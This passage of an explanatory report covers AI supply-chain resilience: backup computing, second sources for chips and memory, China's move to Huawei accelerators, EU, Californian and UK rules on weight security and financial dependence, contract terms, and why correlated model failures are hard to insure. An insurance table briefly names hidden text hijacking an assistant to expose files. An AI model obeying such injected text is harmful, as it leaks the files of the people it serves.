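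A developer could use its research machines as a cheaper reserve. Anthropic spends about four times as much on research computing as on serving customers, so it could in principle replace the lost fifth of its serving capacity by pausing about 5% of its research. But the research machines would need software for serving the model, a copy of the weights and access to customers' requests, which would give attackers more places to steal from.

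The insurer has no research to pause, so it would pay full price for idle capacity. It can still reduce the bill by reserving only enough capacity for urgent claims and letting other claims wait.

Large new sites can concentrate more of a developer's computing in one place even as it adds suppliers. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The campus has more capacity than OpenAI's entire AMD plan, and one storm or power failure could affect the whole campus.

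Borders also limit which machines can replace one another. India's central bank has required payment companies since 2018 to store their payment data only in India, so such a company couldn't use a spare data centre in Virginia for work that involves storing those data. If the insurer has promised to keep its files in Europe, it can count only European capacity as backup. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the vast majority of the capacity in its new TPU deal would be in the United States. Its European capacity includes 133 megawatts in Norway, according to Park. That is under 4% of the TPU deal's 3.5 gigawatts. The insurer would need to ask which European site would take over its work and whether that site could handle the extra load.

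### A second source for advanced chips

A developer can add a cloud provider in months, but building a new source of advanced chips takes years. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory.

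Moving a chip to a different manufacturer takes more work than moving it to another TSMC site. Samsung, Intel and TSMC each have their own rules for laying out circuits, so the chip designer has to redo the layout, pay for new masks (the patterns that light projects onto the silicon), make test chips and correct the faults. This commonly takes about two years.

Qualifying a new memory supplier can also be slow. Samsung was already one of the world's largest memory makers, but it reportedly needed about 18 months to get its 12-layer HBM3E memory through Nvidia's tests, which it passed in September 2025.

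Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States differ because they measure different things. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association estimated that building a factory and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. They attributed much of the gap to government incentives. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. By then TSMC had US subsidies to cover part of its costs.

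Either premium is small compared with the price of an accelerator. Suppose a wafer costs $17,000 and yields 60 usable processors, so each costs about $280 to make. A 20% premium adds less than $60 to an accelerator that may sell for $25,000 or more. Buyers could easily afford this, but it is harder to persuade a manufacturer to spend tens of billions of dollars years before it knows whether it will have customers. Samsung's new factory in Texas fell behind schedule partly because it lacked customers before Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025.

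Europe is further behind. A TSMC-led factory in Dresden is due to start production in 2027. It will cost more than €10 billion, and the German government is paying about half. It will make chips for cars and industrial equipment, using technology too old for leading accelerators. Intel planned a more advanced factory in Magdeburg, with about €10 billion in subsidies, but cancelled it in 2025.

All these factories need ASML's lithography machines for their most advanced chips, so using a second factory does not remove the dependence on ASML. ASML shipped its first extreme ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, and chip makers began using the technology in volume only around 2019. ASML also has critical suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. A rival to ASML would have to reproduce their work as well.

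### China's forced switch to domestic chips

Chinese companies have had to change chip suppliers whether or not it made commercial sense. In October 2022 the US government barred exports of the most advanced accelerators to China, and it widened the ban a year later. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell them. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series.

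Huawei's chips performed much worse than Nvidia's. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips with an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Huawei's system was about 1.7 times as fast, but it used more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity. Each Huawei chip was therefore less than a third as fast as an Nvidia one, and each calculation took about 2.3 times as much energy. A country with plenty of electricity can accept the higher power use. Making enough chips is harder, because China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet machines.

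Software also made it harder to switch chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after the authorities encouraged it to. Even with Huawei engineers helping on site, it could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, and the delay helped its rivals. Huawei's own researchers did train a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips that year, using about 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, but they had the advantage of working for the company that designed them.

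The 910C also relied on foreign suppliers. The research firm TechInsights took samples apart in 2025 and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In September 2025, shortly before those findings came out, Huawei announced that its next generation, the Ascend 950, would use its own high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

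### What a single firm can diversify

China's experience suggests that money and political pressure can create new suppliers far up the supply chain, but only slowly and with worse products at first. A single company has much less choice of suppliers there.

| Layer | The insurer | A leading developer | What needs governments or a whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds and sites | Can add a second | Can add several, each with another copy of the weights | Enough electricity and networks in each region |
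| Accelerators | Can choose only through its cloud or model developer, unless it runs its own model | Can use several after years of software work | Common software that makes switching cheaper |
| Chip factories | No influence | Can order a chip from Samsung or Intel | New factories, with subsidies and several large customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | No influence | Can buy from three makers or use a design that avoids it | A fourth large maker |
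| Extreme ultraviolet machines | No influence | No second source | A rival to ASML, probably after a decade or more |

Most companies should go no further than a second cloud. 凤凰网 reports the analyst Gil Luria's view that using several kinds of chip may not be worth the effort for smaller firms. The insurer can prepare for a chip shortage by reserving computing in advance or owning a server, but neither would replace the output of a chip factory that had stopped production.

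## Laws, contracts and insurance

The level of security that suits one firm can be too low for everyone else. To take invented figures, suppose a security measure costs a developer $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of someone stealing its model's weights by one percentage point. A theft would cost the developer $600 million and do $2 billion of harm to other people, such as the victims of criminals who run the stolen model. The measure would save the developer an average of $6 million a year, so buying it would lose money, even though it would save the developer and the public $26 million in total.

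Firms may diversify too little for a similar reason. An insurer that cannot process claims for a day loses about the same amount whether or not its competitors have stopped too, but garages and policyholders are much worse off if every insurer stops at once. The insurer also cannot see how many competitors rely on its supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model developers are behind more than 80% of AI deployments, and that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same developer, cloud or tool. No single firm has enough reason to pay for research on shared failures, because everyone would benefit from it.

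They also believe that most application developers keep a working backup with another provider. The late moves away from retired models, described earlier, suggest that developers are less prepared than that.

### What the law requires of developers

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

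A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" means. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply. Most leading Western developers signed at least the part on security, while Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and the list has to include outside criminals and insiders. They must also:

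- keep a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights
- encrypt the weights and restrict the software that can reach them
- vet staff who have access
- have outsiders test the defences
- report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days

A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

An earlier draft of the code set RAND's level 3 as the minimum. The final version lets each developer set its own goal. The practical difference may be small, because level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but regulators will find it harder to prove that a developer fell short.

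California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties cover developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration. The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer can comply by following a weak plan. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation. Developers have to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft by a foreign state that causes neither could go unreported in California, although the EU code would require a report within days.

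Congress had passed no federal equivalent by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would set up a federal regulator and let the government stop a model it considers dangerous. Detailed rules on protecting model weights would probably have to come from that regulator.

The AI Act also has security rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance. Providers must protect these systems against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attempts to extract confidential information. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A tool that summarises motor claims would probably not count as high-risk, so the rules may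 never apply to the insurer.

Technical standards supply much of the detail that these laws leave out. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security management, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management. Auditors can certify a company against either standard, but a certificate shows only that the company handles its risks methodically and doesn't establish that its weights are safe. The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with a supplement on generative AI, and the European body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI systems. Security teams use the OWASP lists and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to look up known attack methods.

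### Financial rules on dependence

Most rules about relying on a few suppliers apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that an AI system that supports a financial service falls under DORA like any other information technology.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an insurer must list its model developer in a register of technology contracts. Before it gives a supplier a critical task, it must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, and it needs a plan for leaving that supplier. It must test the systems that support its critical functions every year. Supervisors also select some firms, mostly large ones, for simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. DORA allows but does not require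 a strategy of using several suppliers.

The registers give the European authorities an overview that no single firm has. In November 2025 the authorities used them to designate 19 critical technology suppliers, which they now oversee directly. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The United Kingdom has a similar scheme for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury chooses them, and three regulators oversee them jointly. The Treasury had chosen nine by 17 November 2026, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

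| Designation took effect or was announced | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| 17 November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

Each supplier must map what its critical services depend on, test whether they would survive severe disruption, rehearse its response and report serious incidents. No stand-alone AI developer is on this list either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell models, but designating a cloud company does not automatically bring its models under supervision. The oversight covers only specific services that the financial system relies on.

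The case for designating a model developer is getting stronger. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that outside suppliers provided 53% of financial firms' most important AI systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). But only about 7% of the AI systems surveyed were that important, and the figures do not show how many relied on the same developer. A model may also be easier to replace than a cloud service that holds a bank's records. The Treasury expects the number of designations to stay small.

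### What the financial authorities have said

Officials have become more worried since 2025. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible risk to the whole financial system. The Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* treats advances in AI agents and open-weight models as a growing cyber and operational threat. It adds that shared technologies and providers are linking financial firms more closely. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had told the G20 in August that such risks "will not respect national borders", according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

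The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data on firms' dependence on suppliers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had recommended a year earlier that supervisors ask firms to map the data, models and infrastructure they share. The IMF's October 2025 stability report focused more on the share of stock market value concentrated in a few technology companies.

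Claudia Buch, the European Central Bank's head of banking supervision, warned in July 2026 of "potentially profound implications" for the security of banks' systems, according to the business magazine Raconteur. As an example of dependence, the magazine also reports that UK banks had only restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, a restriction the government's AI adviser called a wake-up call.

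Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that the British Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the authorities were doing too little and found that their approach exposed the public to "potentially serious harm". The committee asked for stress tests specific to AI.

The Bank plans to include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms withstand cyberattacks and restore services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the authorities scheduled a December exercise on handling several AI-related incidents at once. These exercises should reveal weaknesses in recovery plans, but they do not provide firms with alternative suppliers.

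### When a model stays up but answers wrongly

Shelby objects that resilience rules suit outages better than AI's less visible failures. British rules require a firm to limit how much disruption each important service can tolerate, which firms usually express in hours. Shelby's example is a lender whose credit model starts to score a new group of customers. The model becomes less and less accurate but still answers every application on time, so the lender records no breach of its limit. Anthropic's bugs of August 2025 were a real case of this kind.

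The objection applies more to common practice than to the rules themselves. British rules define a firm's limit as a length of time plus any other relevant measure, which could be a rate of wrong answers. DORA's definition of an incident covers harm to the integrity of data as well as to its availability. A firm can therefore treat a bad enough run of answers as a failure, but it has to choose the threshold and look for the errors.

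The insurer could have staff recheck 200 randomly chosen summaries a week. Suppose 10% normally contain a mistake, and the insurer raises an alarm when staff find 30 or more faulty summaries in a week. Chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubled to 20%, the check would have about a 97% chance of catching the change in the first week. A smaller increase would take longer to detect, and rare but expensive mistakes would need a separate check.

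Many firms are poorly equipped to do this with a model they didn't build. In the survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% reported it for those they had bought. Shelby adds that the staff who check a model's accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with those who plan for outages, so a model can pass both reviews without anyone asking what happens when it is wrong.

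Good checks at each firm can still miss a problem that appears only across firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that AI agents at different institutions could react to the same information and worsen market swings. Each agent might still be running normally and making a defensible choice for its owner.

### What a contract can secure

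A customer that knows little about its supplier's systems depends heavily on the supplier's promises. In the British survey, 81% of respondents said they relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for AI they had not built.

| Contract term | What it gives the insurer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Time to test a replacement before a price rise or a model's retirement | No help against a sudden government order |
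| Exit help | Continued service during the move, and data in a usable format | Prompts and agents still need retesting |
| Disclosure of sub-suppliers | A list of who else holds its files, and a way to see whether two developers share a cloud | The list can change after signing |
| Audit rights | A chance to check the supplier's security claims | Auditors see sensitive details that could leak |
| Incident reporting | Early warning, so that it can replace keys and tell its customers | The supplier must first notice the breach |

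DORA requires versions of most of these terms when a supplier supports a critical function. The duty falls on the financial firm, but it also helps the firm negotiate, because no bank or insurer in the EU can lawfully give that work to a supplier that refuses the terms.

Other small customers rarely have such power. A developer with hundreds of thousands of customers will not negotiate with each one or let each send auditors, and it loses little if one leaves. Small customers can share the cost of an audit, or buy the model through a cloud company that already offers stronger terms. Some general laws also help. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to disclose its subcontractors and report breaches without undue delay. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud provider can require at most two months' notice from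 a customer who wants to leave. From January 2027, the provider also cannot charge customers for switching.

Compensation is usually small compared with the damage. Suppose the insurer pays a developer $2 million a year, and the contract refunds 25% of the monthly bill after a serious outage. If an outage costs the insurer $10,100 an hour, a 15-hour outage would cost it about $150,000 and bring a refund of about $42,000. Standard terms often exclude compensation for the customer's lost business.

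### Why insurance works for one client but not for thousands

Insurance could cover losses that contracts leave out. An insurer can bear a large loss at one client because most of its other clients have no loss that year. That is no longer true when one model failure causes losses at many clients at once.

Suppose an insurance company sells AI cover to 10,000 firms. Each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss.

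| | Losses are independent | One event hits every client |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |
| Approximate premium per client | Just over $10,000 | $110,000 |

If investors want a 10% yearly return on the money held ready for a very bad year, setting aside $10 billion adds $1 billion a year to the premiums, or $100,000 per client on top of the $10,000 in expected claims. An actual insurance company could charge less, because the same reserves can also back its cover for houses and ships. But few firms would pay close to $110,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

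Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reach the same conclusion by applying six traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable. The risk of a widely used model failing does not meet three of them, because losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and a sufficient premium would be too high. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that covers the combined loss across many clients.

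For losses at a single firm, there is more choice.

| Loss | What insurance companies publicly say |
|---|---|
| An AI system gives a customer false information | Several AI policies cover it, including those of the specialists Armilla and AIUC |
| A model becomes less accurate over time | Munich Re has backed performance guarantees since 2018 |
| Hidden text hijacks an assistant and exposes files | A cyber policy may pay, depending on whether its wording treats this as unauthorised access |
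| Generative AI leads to a claim under a US general liability policy | Insurance companies have been able to add a standard exclusion since 1 January 2026 |
| A model developer's outage stops many clients | AI policies commonly exclude it |

Where the advertising or public filings for an insurance product addressed a threat, the insurer claimed to cover it 53% of the time, left cover unclear 28% of the time and excluded it 20% of the time. Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper limit because they did not work from signed policies. Cover does not closely follow recorded harm. A companion study of 3,054 incidents found none caused by a model's declining accuracy, yet seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

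Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from "silent" cover, meaning older policies that do not mention AI. A client with such a policy may learn only after a loss whether it is covered, and the insurer may have charged nothing for the risk. Most new AI policies limit payouts to tens of millions of dollars. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI policies and would gain from a larger market. But Leung and colleagues, who report no financial interest in the companies they studied, also warn about unclear cover.

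Excluding a developer's failures is also hard. If the insurer's assistant approves a false claim, the cause could be the developer's model, the insurer's own instructions or a forged invoice. Trout and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce such an exclusion without logs that show where the error began.

Investors or governments could take on part of the shared risk. An insurer could sell a catastrophe bond, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Leung and colleagues say that AI has no accepted trigger for such a bond, because the length of an outage may be a poor guide to the losses it causes. A government could promise to pay losses above some threshold, as the United States did for terrorism after insurers stopped covering it following the September 2001 attacks. Leung and colleagues think a government is unlikely to do this for AI before a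 major loss has occurred.

Until then, insurers can at least reward clients who could keep working through a developer's failure. They would have to check that a client's second supplier can take over, and price the added risk of a data breach. A second supplier reduces claims for lost business but can increase claims for stolen files, so an insurer that sells both kinds of cover has reason to assess them together.
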